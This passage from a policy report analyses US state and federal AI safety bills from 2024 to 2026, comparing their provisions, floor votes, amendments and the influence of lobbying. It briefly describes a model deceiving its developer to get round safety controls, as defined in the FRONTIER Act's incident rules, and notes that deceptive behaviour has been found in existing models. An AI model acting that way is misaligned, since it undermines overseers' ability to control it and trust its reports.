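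Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years "in some cases", according to the Los Angeles Times. The sponsors compare this maximum with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

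The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence during September. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short summary from the start of the month, included any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. In the release that accompanied the finished bill, reprinted by Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a system has to exceed human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover systems able to disempower humanity. Axios reported that on the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model that its president said might already qualify as artificial general intelligence. If he was right, the earlier wording could have banned a product already on the market, while the later wording would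 probably have made it subject only to the pause.

*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills in Britain and the United States that aim to prohibit superintelligence. ControlAI, a London campaign group, has pressed for such a law in the United Kingdom. If the same group had written both bills, opponents could more easily present them as a single international campaign. However, in their releases, the American sponsors credit no outside group with drafting their text, so any claim of shared authorship needs separate evidence.

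### The moderate bills

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both California bills, SB 1047 and SB 53. SB 1047, as the legislature passed it in 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Developers had to write a safety plan before training, publish a redacted copy, hire an independent auditor each year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They also had to be able to shut their models down. Its successor, SB 53, dropped the audits and the shutdown requirement but kept published plans and incident reports. The final version of New York's RAISE Act, which State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored, contains similar duties. Illinois's SB 315 is similar to these laws but adds annual independent audits.

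LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 and records its referral to two House committees, Energy and Commerce first. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and divides their developers into three tiers. All developers would have to publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents. "Large" developers, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years, would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly compliance audit. "Very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion, would have to retain an independent verification organisation, a licensed body that continuously assesses whether their safety measures are adequate.

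The federal bill uses a spending test, while California's law reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up that had raised billions of dollars but sold little could fall below California's threshold and still be a large developer under the federal bill.

### Comparing the provisions

The table compares seven of these proposals on nine provisions. It uses SB 1047 as passed, the RAISE Act as amended after signing, and the FRONTIER Act as introduced. "Not listed" means the sponsors' or authors' descriptions don't mention the provision, though the full text may contain it.

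| Provision | Center for AI Policy draft (2024) | Data centre moratorium (2026) | Superintelligence ban (2026) | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (2025) | FRONTIER Act (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit before training | Yes | No, but a later law must provide for safety review | Yes, a charter after the pause | No | No | No | No |
| Power to halt | Yes, in emergencies | Automatic halt to construction | Automatic pause on advanced AI | Partly, through the developer's own shutdown ability and the courts | No | No | Yes, for imminent catastrophic risk |
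| Outright ban | Not listed | Temporary, on construction only | Yes, permanent | No | No | No | No |
| Criminal penalties | Yes | Not listed | Yes, up to 20 years in prison | No | No | No | Yes, for willful violations of a suspension order |
| Hardware tracking | Yes | Yes, for every AI data centre | Not listed | Partly, through customer records at large computing clusters | No | No | No |
| Independent audits | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed; the department would review models itself | Yes | No | No | Yes |
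| Incident reports | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Published safety plans | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed; companies would submit plans to the department | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum fine | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed; companies could be dissolved | 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for breaking a suspension order |

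The lower half of the table matters as much as the upper half. Contrast works best if people see the two proposals as stronger and weaker versions of the same thing, but a ban that doesn't require companies to publish plans or report incidents is not just a stronger transparency law. The two bills do different jobs, so a legislator could support both. Someone who mainly wants the public to know what AI companies are doing might prefer the moderate bill on its merits.

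Counting provisions gives a misleading measure of the gap. Of the powers in the first four rows, which are the most coercive, the superintelligence ban has all four, the Center for AI Policy's draft has three and the FRONTIER Act has two. The moratorium has one or two, depending on whether a temporary ban counts, and SB 53 has none. The count wrongly makes the FRONTIER Act look about as severe as the moratorium. The moratorium would halt an industry's construction on the day it passed, whereas the FRONTIER Act would only add paperwork for most models.

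A better test is what happens to a developer if the government does nothing. The three maximalist drafts bar the developer from training, building or releasing until an agency or Congress has acted, whereas the moderate bills let it proceed unless an official or a court intervenes. The default also determines who benefits from delay. If the new Department of Artificial Intelligence took three years to write its rules, the pause would last three years, but developers would keep training models while the Commerce Department took just as long under the FRONTIER Act.

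The compute thresholds confirm this ranking. The pause would apply from 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, so it would cover more developers. The lower threshold is not radical in itself, since the European Union's AI Act also uses it to identify the general-purpose models with the heaviest duties. The pause is extreme because it would halt the development of models above that threshold, while the AI Act requires evaluation and reporting for them.

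Fines are difficult to compare because the bills calculate them differently. For one violation lasting 30 days, SB 53 would allow a fine of up to $1 million, and the federal FRONTIER Act up to $30 million for an ordinary breach or $300 million for defying a suspension order. SB 1047's largest penalties applied only to violations that caused harm or threatened public safety, and they rose with the size of the model. A first such violation involving a model that took $1 billion of computing power to train could have brought a $100 million penalty. The FRONTIER Act therefore has stronger penalties than calling it a transparency measure suggests, and for long violations its maximum fine could exceed that of SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed.

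Two entries in the ban's column also needed judgement. It is unclear whether the bill bans systems with what its sponsors call "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans, help design weapons of mass destruction or modify their own functions. Roll Call reports that Casar described a ban on such systems, but Stan reports that the sponsors' summary treats self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. The table counts only the ban on superintelligence itself, because every account includes it.

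If Casar's description is right, the gap is wider than the table shows. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" when its model deceives the developer to get round safety controls and this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Casar says his bill would make a system illegal if it is capable of deceiving people. Researchers have already found deceptive behaviour in several existing models, so the ban could apply to them as well as to future systems.

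The other judgement was to count the charter as a permit required before training, although most reports emphasise approval before release. Companies would have to submit plans before development as well as obtain the charter, which is closer to a permit than to an inspection of a finished product.

### The suspension power in the FRONTIER Act

Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license verification organisations, which act as auditors, while developers would only have to register. An opponent could still say accurately that the bill creates a federal licensing regime, and a listener might well picture permits for AI models. This is one way an association effect could start without any false statement.

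The power to suspend a model is a more substantial overlap. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order, based on a preliminary finding, would expire after 45 days. A final order would expire after 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. A verification organisation that discovered such a risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary.

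These limits make the power much narrower than a pause on all advanced AI. It would apply to one developer's model at a time, and the government would have to keep proving its case. The same section also limits government power, because it bars other federal officials from restricting a frontier model on these grounds by any other route.

The power is defined more broadly than its name suggests. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Such a risk is "imminent" if it is "present or impending". Read literally, that definition would cover a model that poses a material risk today even if the harm were years away. A court might well interpret "imminent" more strictly, but a cautious developer would have to consider the broader reading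 when planning a release.

This suspension power weakens the argument that the FRONTIER Act is moderate because it only requires disclosure. For a study of contrast effects, SB 53 is a clearer comparison with the ban because it gives officials no power to halt a model. But SB 53 was law a year before the ban appeared, so the ban cannot have helped it pass. The ban could still affect the federal FRONTIER Act's chances of passing, but it differs less from that bill than from SB 53.

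The sponsors' drafts have moved in both directions. Obernolte and Trahan's June discussion draft protected whistleblowers, but according to the commentary *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the FRONTIER Act does not. On this provision, the Center for AI Policy's licensing draft is closer than the FRONTIER Act to SB 53, which protects whistleblowers. Anyone measuring the gap should therefore state which version of each text they used, especially if the moderate bill changes after a maximalist one appears.

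### Licensing was a mainstream proposal in 2023

Whether a licensing bill counts as "maximalist" depends on the date. On 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the government should create an agency to license AI development above a certain scale of capabilities, with the power to withdraw a licence. That September, the subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework for AI legislation under which an independent oversight body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models.

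Licensing was already a familiar idea in Washington when the Center for AI Policy published its permit system, seven months after the senators' framework. Advocates of licensing included the head of the best-known AI company and senior senators from both parties. Their support does not show that most of Congress wanted licences, because the framework was not a bill and critics argued at the time that licensing would protect large companies from competition. The draft's criminal penalties, hardware monitoring and emergency powers did more to make it extreme than its permits did.

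Milder forms of federal review continued to attract support from both parties. In December 2024, Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, which would have put the office in the Commerce Department. Its cosponsors included Angus King, an independent from Maine, and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat. Hawley returned to the subject with the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which would require the Energy Department to set up an evaluation programme for advanced AI. Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025) lists cosponsors from Connecticut and Tennessee and a fine of at least $1 million for each day of a violation. The FRONTIER Act sets $1 million as the maximum daily fine.

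These bills fall between the two groups in the table, and they make a flank effect harder to identify. A legislator who thought SB 53 looked modest in late 2025 could as plausibly have been comparing it with Hawley's bill as with a model bill they may never have seen. The intermediate bills also make it harder to argue that only fringe groups wanted the government to test or approve AI systems.

By June 2026 the administration's executive order on AI had ruled out mandatory licensing, so a permit bill was further from official policy than it had been three years earlier. Next to the ban bill's permanent prohibition, however, a licensing system that allows development to continue could now look like a compromise. The same 2024 text might therefore have worked as a radical flank for SB 1047 and as a middle option in the debate over the ban. A sound comparison would rank each draft against the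 other proposals under discussion at the time rather than on one fixed scale for all three years.

### Who had seen the drafts

The drafts differed widely in reach. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2024) offered its text to congressional offices to use in whole or in part, and named no sponsor. A bill without a sponsor gets no number or committee referral, and no legislator has to decide whether to cosponsor it. Staff who met the group could have known the draft well, but most legislators had no reason to look at it.

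Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, two months before the model bill appeared, so the published draft cannot have made his original text look reasonable when he wrote it. It could only have affected how others later received SB 1047 or how its text changed.

The data centre moratorium had well-known sponsors and was formally introduced as S. 4214, but it had little visible support in the Senate. Legisletter's *S. 4214* (2026) listed no cosponsors four weeks after Sanders introduced it. Data centres are a local issue in many states because of their electricity and water use, so the bill may have been better known to voters than to AI policy staff. Those voters might not have connected it with safety audits, which would make a contrast or association effect on the FRONTIER Act less likely.

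The superintelligence ban was much better placed to get attention. It had a sponsor in each chamber, and one of them, Casar, chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. The Associated Press received the text in advance, and its report ran nationally on the day of release. The bill also came out during the Chinese president's state visit to Washington, a week when AI was already a leading subject of political news. If any of these drafts affected how federal legislators saw a moderate bill, it was most likely this one.

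Sen. Bernie Sanders's proposed ban became public in two stages, and some reports confuse them. MeriTalk states that he introduced the legislation on 3 September, but his office released only an outline that day. Anyone who took a position on the ban before 23 September was responding to the outline, which defined superintelligence more broadly than the later version.

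## What state votes and amendments show, 2024 to 2026

State records from 2024 to 2026 show little evidence that a maximalist draft helped or harmed a moderate AI bill. They better support the narrower claim that SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, helped lead to California's lighter SB 53 a year later. Even in that case, the veto and the expert group Newsom convened afterward probably mattered more than any contrast between the two texts. Pressure from AI companies plausibly explains several of the changes that weakened these bills, but it did not stop Illinois from adding audits in 2026.

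### How to read a roll call for a flank effect

To look for a flank effect, a researcher uses roll calls, which record how each legislator voted, to compare each party's support for the moderate bill before and after the maximalist draft became public. A positive effect should win over undecided or opposed legislators, and a negative effect should drive some supporters away. Changes in individual members' votes are more informative than changes in totals, because elections and absences also affect totals.

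In California a bill needs a majority of all seats, 41 of 80 in the Assembly and 21 of 40 in the Senate, so a member who doesn't vote hurts a bill as much as one who votes no.

A comparison bill helps to remove the effect of general interest in AI:

estimated effect = (change in support for the moderate bill) − (change in support for the comparison bill)

Suppose Republican support for an audit bill rises from 60% to 70% after a ban draft appears, while Republican support for a bill on AI in schools rises from 60% to 66%. The estimated flank effect is then four percentage points.

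If association with a maximalist draft is hurting a moderate bill, the bill's sponsor has a reason to remove provisions that resemble the draft, such as a new agency, a power to halt training or criminal penalties. Amendments that remove them can therefore be evidence of a radical flank effect. But companies often dislike the same provisions for their own reasons, so a researcher has to find out who asked for the change and why.

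Official counts are worth finding because early reports understated the Assembly votes for both SB 1047 and SB 53. Fortune (2024) reported that the Assembly passed SB 1047 by 41–9, but the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) records 48–16. For SB 53, the law firm Fisher Phillips gave an Assembly vote of 45–7, as did the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a Senate floor analysis written before the roll call was available. The action history on LegiScan's *CA SB53* shows a final count of 59–7. The early figures probably leave out members who added their votes later, which the Assembly allows.

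| Bill and chamber | Date of vote | Ayes–noes | Text at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California Senate | 21 May 2024 | 32–1 | Before the August amendments |
| SB 1047, California Assembly | 28 August 2024 | 48–16 | Final |
| SB 1047, California Senate | 29 August 2024 | 30–9 | Final |
| SB 53, California Senate | 28 May 2025 | 37–0 | Before the transparency duties |
| RAISE Act, New York Senate | June 2025 | 58–1 | Before the governor's changes |
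| RAISE Act, New York Assembly | June 2025 | 119–22 | Before the governor's changes |
| SB 53, California Assembly | 12 September 2025 | 59–7 | Final |
| SB 53, California Senate | 13 September 2025 | 29–8 | Final |
| SB 813, California Senate | 27 January 2026 | 31–7 | Before changes in the Assembly |
| SB 315, Illinois Senate | May 2026 | 52–5 | Final |
| SB 315, Illinois House | May 2026 | 110–0 | Final |

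Majorities this large leave little room for a positive flank effect to show. In the 118-seat Illinois House, 110 members voted for SB 315 and nobody voted against it, so such an effect could have added at most eight more yes votes. There are also few bills to compare, and they are not independent tests because legislators in each state borrowed from earlier states.

Floor votes also leave out most bills. MultiState's *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* (2025) reports that the firm was tracking 1,093 AI bills across the 50 states that year. If a maximalist draft led a committee chair to shelve a transparency bill, there would be no roll call to study. A draft might also lead a chair to schedule a bill that would otherwise have waited.

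Finally, a governor decides alone whether to veto a bill. Overriding Newsom's veto of SB 1047 would have taken two-thirds of each chamber, which in the Assembly is 54 votes, six more than the bill had received. A flank effect on Newsom's decision would therefore have mattered more than one that changed a few legislators' votes.

### The 2024 model bill and SB 1047

Wiener introduced SB 1047 two months before the Center for AI Policy released its model bill on 9 April 2024, so the model bill could have affected only how legislators received or amended SB 1047. Both chambers held all their floor votes on SB 1047 after that date, which leaves no earlier floor vote for comparison.

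The first Senate vote, six weeks after the draft appeared, shows no sign of harm. LegiScan's *Votes* lists 32 ayes, one no and seven senators not voting. By 29 August the count was 30–9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The bill lost only two ayes, so most of the added opposition came from senators who had not voted in May. Wiener had weakened the bill in the meantime, so opposition should have fallen if senators were reacting mainly to how strict it was.

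The Assembly vote shows the same pattern in more detail. The journal does not print party labels, but each member's party can be looked up by name. The 77 members who had voted on a housing bill minutes earlier split on SB 1047 as follows:

| Party | Aye | No | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 46 | 7 | 7 |
| Republicans | 2 | 9 | 6 |

About a quarter of these Democrats therefore withheld their support from a Democratic senator's bill, though they were not simply hostile to AI regulation. On the same afternoon, the Assembly voted 73–0 for SB 942, which requires large providers of generative AI to help people identify AI-generated content. The 73 included 14 of the 16 members who opposed SB 1047. SB 942 is only a rough comparison, because it does not deal with catastrophic risk and few people would connect it with a permit system for advanced AI.

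Some members changed position over the summer. According to Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024), Democrat Jacqui Irwin voted for the bill in the Assembly's privacy committee on 18 June, while Republicans Diane Dixon, Joshua Hoover and Joe Patterson did not vote. On 28 August all four voted no. The model bill had been public for ten weeks before the committee vote, so its publication is a poor explanation for the later change. The campaign against SB 1047 fits the timing better, because companies, investors and several California Democrats in Congress stepped up their criticism between the two votes.

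The August 2024 amendments look more like evidence of association. Wiener removed a proposed Frontier Model Division, replaced criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones and limited the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. The model bill also contained a new agency and criminal liability, so a sponsor who wanted to distance his bill from it might have made the same changes.

A simpler explanation is that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had written to legislators in July asking them to drop the division and limit enforcement before harm. It objected to what SB 1047 itself would do. Wiener also kept provisions that an opponent could easily have compared with a power to halt AI. According to the digest in CalMatters' *SB 1047*, developers still had to be able to carry out a full shutdown, and a new Board of Frontier Models would approve regulations on which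 models the law covered. If Wiener had worried mainly that the bill resembled a maximalist draft, he would probably have started by removing the shutdown requirement.

Newsom's reasons for the veto also concerned the bill itself. In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he criticised the use of cost and computing power to decide which models to regulate. He argued that small, specialised models might be equally dangerous and that the bill could create a "false sense of security". The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) quotes his further complaint that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings. None of these objections concerns permits or bans. Newsom may not have mentioned every influence on his decision, but the claim that the model bill led him to veto SB 1047 would need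 direct evidence from a document or an interview.

### SB 1047 as a flank for SB 53

SB 1047 is a better candidate for a radical flank in California than the model bill. It was moderate by this report's definition because it would not have required developers to get a permit, but it was much stricter than SB 53. Legislators also knew about it. *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a staff analysis for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's hearing on 11 September 2025, begins with SB 1047, its veto and the expert group that followed. The committee approved SB 53 that day by 12 to 1.

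In the Assembly, 89% of votes cast were in favour of SB 53, up from 75% for SB 1047. In the Senate, the share barely changed, from 77% to 78%. A contrast effect could differ between chambers, but it would be odd for one to influence the Assembly strongly and the Senate hardly at all. The 2024 elections had also changed the membership of both chambers, and SB 53 required less of companies, which would have attracted votes even if nobody remembered SB 1047.

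The content of SB 53 affected its support in the Senate. When senators approved it 37–0 in May 2025, with all ten Republicans in favour, it dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing programme. In July Wiener added duties to publish safety plans and report incidents, and in September eight senators voted against the amended bill. Senators could compare the bill with SB 1047 both times, so contrast with SB 1047 cannot explain the loss of support. The 37–0 vote predates the transparency duties, so it does not show unanimous support for AI transparency and is the wrong figure to compare with the votes on SB 1047.

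The clearest link between SB 1047 and SB 53 is a series of official decisions. Newsom acknowledged in his veto message that SB 1047 had "magnified the conversation" about threats from AI, and he then convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. According to the Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, the group's June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, and SB 53 was an attempt to enact them. Without SB 1047, there would probably have been no working group, at least not in that form, and SB 53 might have reached the governor later or without the experts' support.

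This amounts to a positive effect, mainly through the attention channel. However, it is a poor precedent for most maximalist drafts, because SB 1047 had passed both chambers. Newsom had to sign it or explain why not, and he had a reason to show that he took the problem seriously. A governor faces no such pressure from a model bill without a sponsor.

The two California bills also had the same author, Wiener. In what psychologists call the "door-in-the-face" technique, someone makes a large request, accepts a refusal and then makes a smaller one. People may agree to the smaller request because it looks like a concession they should return. Newsom could have responded to Wiener this way. If he did, the two bills would be little evidence about the effect of drafts from outside groups, because a governor owes Wiener no concession for abandoning a bill that someone else wrote.

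Wiener called SB 1047 a "light touch" bill after the Assembly vote, Andrews reports in *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, so he was not presenting it as an extreme option. In 2025 he distinguished it from SB 53, describing SB 1047 as focused on liability and SB 53 as focused on transparency. That distinction may have reassured legislators who had disliked the earlier bill, and it is close to the distancing that McCammon and colleagues found useful to moderates in Texas. But it also accurately described how the text had changed, so it is hard to say how much of any reassurance came from the comparison rather than from the changes themselves.

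Newsom's two explanations are harder to reconcile. His veto message objected to rules based on the cost and computing power of models, but SB 53 also applies only to models above a computing threshold and reserves its main duties for large companies. That objection therefore cannot fully explain the different outcomes. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) praised the bill as "carefully designed" and said it would build public trust while encouraging innovation. Newsom may have found SB 53 modest beside its predecessor, welcomed a bill based on a report he had requested, or faced less opposition from companies, and the two messages are consistent with all three possibilities.

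Companies' positions did change. In August 2024 Anthropic wrote that SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but it did not formally endorse the bill. In September 2025 it endorsed SB 53, a small shift towards a lighter bill. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, wrote to Newsom in August 2025 asking California to accept compliance with federal or European rules in place of separate state rules. Its interest in a single set of rules best explains the letter.

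There is little reason to think either company was making a concession to avoid the return of SB 1047. Newsom, who had just vetoed that bill, would be governor until January 2027, so the threat was weak. SB 53 also mostly required what the largest developers had already promised to do. Several were voluntarily publishing safety frameworks, and a law would mainly prevent them or their competitors from stopping.

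The veto of SB 1047 may also have made SB 53 weaker than it needed to be. The July version would have required independent audits from 2030, but Wiener removed that requirement in September. After losing one bill to a veto, he had good reason to avoid giving Newsom an excuse to reject another. If he gave up more than Newsom would have insisted on, SB 1047 both helped SB 53 pass and weakened it.

### New York's changes at signature

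The New York votes are weak evidence of support for the final law, because the large majorities in June 2025 voted for a stricter text. In New York, a governor can agree to sign a bill if the legislature promises to amend it in the next session, and Hochul did this with the RAISE Act in December 2025.

As passed, the RAISE Act would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The agreement removed the bar on release and cut each maximum fine by 90%. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), New York also initially passed something similar to the audit requirement Illinois later adopted. The amended law has no such requirement.

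The bar on release is the provision most like a maximalist draft, because it could have kept a finished model off the market. Removing it would be consistent with an association effect, but the provisions on audits and the size of fines also changed, and neither resembles a ban. The changes look more like an attempt to match SB 53, which also has a $1 million maximum and no audits. Hochul presented the agreement as building on California's framework. SB 53 was by then a signed law that companies had accepted, so she had a ready alternative to the legislature's text, and this appears to have led New York to weaken its stricter bill.

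### Illinois and California turn to audits

In 2026, Illinois legislators went further than California and New York with SB 315, which includes annual audits of whether large developers are following their own published safety plans. *Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements* (2026) reports a 52–5 Senate vote on 22 May. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) confirms that the House vote was unanimous, and Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) puts the count at 110–0.

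The ban bill cannot explain these votes, because Sanders did not announce it until September. His data centre moratorium had been public since March, but if it had affected the votes, there should be some evidence, such as a legislator calling audits the reasonable alternative to a construction halt. The available explanations are different. In WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026), Governor JB Pritzker said that Congress and the president should be passing similar laws but had been unwilling. CBS News' *Pritzker signs new Illinois law creating accountability for artificial intelligence developers* reports that legislators had based the bill on the California and New York laws and wanted to advance a national standard.

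Existing laws may have made SB 315 easier to support. By 2026 California already required the largest developers to publish safety plans, so Illinois was adding a check on existing plans, not creating a new system. This differs from a radical flank effect because supporters of audits benefited from an earlier, milder law.

California returned to audits in September 2026, when Newsom signed two bills together. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) shows that senators were already considering AB 1405 in July 2025, so it was not a response to any 2026 draft.

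SB 813 passed the Senate by 31 votes to 7 in January 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *California AI Standards and Safety Commission*. One version of the bill would have created a state commission to write standards for auditors. Analyzing that version, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that industry, federal policymakers and other states increasingly supported independent evaluation. If so, support for audits was growing before the ban bill appeared.

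California's legislature had to pass bills by 31 August, three days before Sanders announced the ban, so the ban could not have won either bill any votes. At most, it could have influenced Newsom's decision to sign. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, published by his office, Senator Jerry McNerney, SB 813's author, gave two other reasons for the law: Washington's failure to act and evidence that week of the dangers of AI agents. Newsom had also signed SB 53 a year earlier, and rules for auditors were a modest next step.

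### Lobbying and Leading the Future

The rival account is that companies and their political spending determined how strict these laws were. It is well supported for SB 1047. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes an intense campaign by the technology industry to defeat the bill, and *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) names OpenAI among its opponents. The timing of the growing opposition fits this campaign, and some of the August amendments match Anthropic's requests. No comparable evidence links the changes to the Center for AI Policy's draft.

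It is less clear that lobbying caused the veto. Newsom's stated objections partly overlapped with the industry's, particularly on innovation, but he may have reached those views on his own. Both chambers also passed the bill despite the industry's campaign against it.

Leading the Future, a super PAC, opposes strict state AI laws and favours a single national framework. It launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

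The committee did not exist when Newsom vetoed SB 1047 or when the working group recommended transparency, so it could not have influenced either decision. Wiener removed the audit requirement from SB 53 less than two weeks after the committee launched. The threat of election spending could have added to the pressure on legislators, but Newsom's earlier veto was already a strong reason for caution.

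New York is the most plausible case. In November 2025, the super PAC Leading the Future chose as its first target Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's Assembly sponsor, who was running for Congress. Hochul and legislators agreed on her changes to the act the next month, shortly before her own election year. But President Trump also signed an executive order against state AI laws that December, and California's law offered an easy compromise. Because these pressures coincided, the timing alone cannot show how much the super PAC contributed to the changes.

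Illinois is the main evidence against the view that the committee's money generally weakens state laws. Nine months after the committee launched, legislators there approved annual audits in SB 315 with five votes against. People who hold this view could reply that the bill might have been stricter without the threat of that spending, but they would need an earlier draft or a dropped amendment as evidence.

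Leading the Future's decision to target Bores is also relevant to the claim that maximalist drafts provoke opposition to moderate bills. He had sponsored a bill on safety plans and incident reports, not a licence or a ban. No member of Congress had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence by late 2025, so the committee's backers did not need such a bill to justify campaigning against moderate legislation.

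## What happened in Congress after the superintelligence ban bill

Events in Congress in the autumn of 2026 provide no clear evidence that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act helped or harmed moderate AI bills. A bipartisan Senate bill on AI safety seemed to make progress a week after Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the proposed ban, but talks on it had stopped by the end of September. In press reports from those weeks, none of the Senate bill's main negotiators is quoted crediting or blaming the ban. President Trump's opposition, the coming election and a long dispute over state laws could be enough to explain why the talks stopped.

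The months after the ban was announced are still the closest thing to a test of whether a maximalist bill affects moderate AI legislation. Unlike the Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill, the ban had a sponsor in each chamber, and legislators were considering several moderate federal bills in the same weeks. But this is only one case, and other events that could have changed votes happened within days of the announcement.

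The table lists the main events and any evidence connecting them to the ban. The FRONTIER Act appears under July because Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released only a discussion draft in June.

| Date (2026) | Event | Evidence of a link to the ban |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act | None possible, as the ban came later |
| 3 September | Sanders and Casar announce the ban | – |
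| 9 September | OpenAI calls for mandatory national rules | Weak: it had sought mandatory reviews of models since June |
| 10 September | Semafor reports momentum for a bipartisan Senate bill | Timing only |
| 11 September | Semafor reports new disagreements over that bill | Weak: the ban had not changed since the day before |
| 15 September | House Speaker Mike Johnson rejects a "moratorium" on AI | Possible, but he did not name the bill |
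| 23 September | Sanders and Casar publish the ban's text | – |
| 29 September | Senators say the bipartisan talks are at a standstill | None in Senator Ted Cruz's explanation |
| 29 September | Cruz blocks a bill to create an AI Safety Board | None in his stated reasons |
| 29 September | Trump and technology executives sign a voluntary accord | None in their reported remarks |
| 3 November | Democrats win control of the Senate from January | Unclear |
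| 30 November | Dario Amodei of Anthropic outlines possible legislation | Indirect: he rejects a pause |
| 30 November | Casar replies that the answer is a ban | Direct |
| December | Sanders says he will revive the ban in January | – |

### What the negotiators said

Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, called the Senate bill the most likely vehicle for action that year. Its negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. According to Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report, they were debating measures that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test their products.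 They were also considering a role for federal courts when the government wanted to block a model's release, and a clause to stop states from enforcing their own laws on some AI risks.

The bill was therefore similar to the FRONTIER Act, with audits, some power to stop a release and some preemption of state laws. Its origins also long predated the ban. Aides told Roll Call (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026) that it built on legislation Thune and Klobuchar had advanced out of committee in the previous Congress.

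On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. The report came seven days after the ban was announced, so a supporter of the ban could read the momentum as a positive effect. A day later, Gold reported disputes over how far the bill should go. The ban does not explain this change well, because its outline was public on both days and its text did not appear until 23 September. The bill's prospects may also have changed less than the two headlines suggest.

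Thune told reporters on 14 September that Congress could guard against the gravest threats without weakening the United States in the AI race. In the remarks that Reuters and Roll Call quote, he did not compare his bill with the ban or any other proposal. Klobuchar's statement likewise kept to the bill's contents, such as a requirement that developers work with government experts to test their models.

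On 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said that the two parties had not yet agreed on the bill and that his committee could now take it up only in the lame-duck session, between the election and the start of the new Congress. He said this frustrated him.

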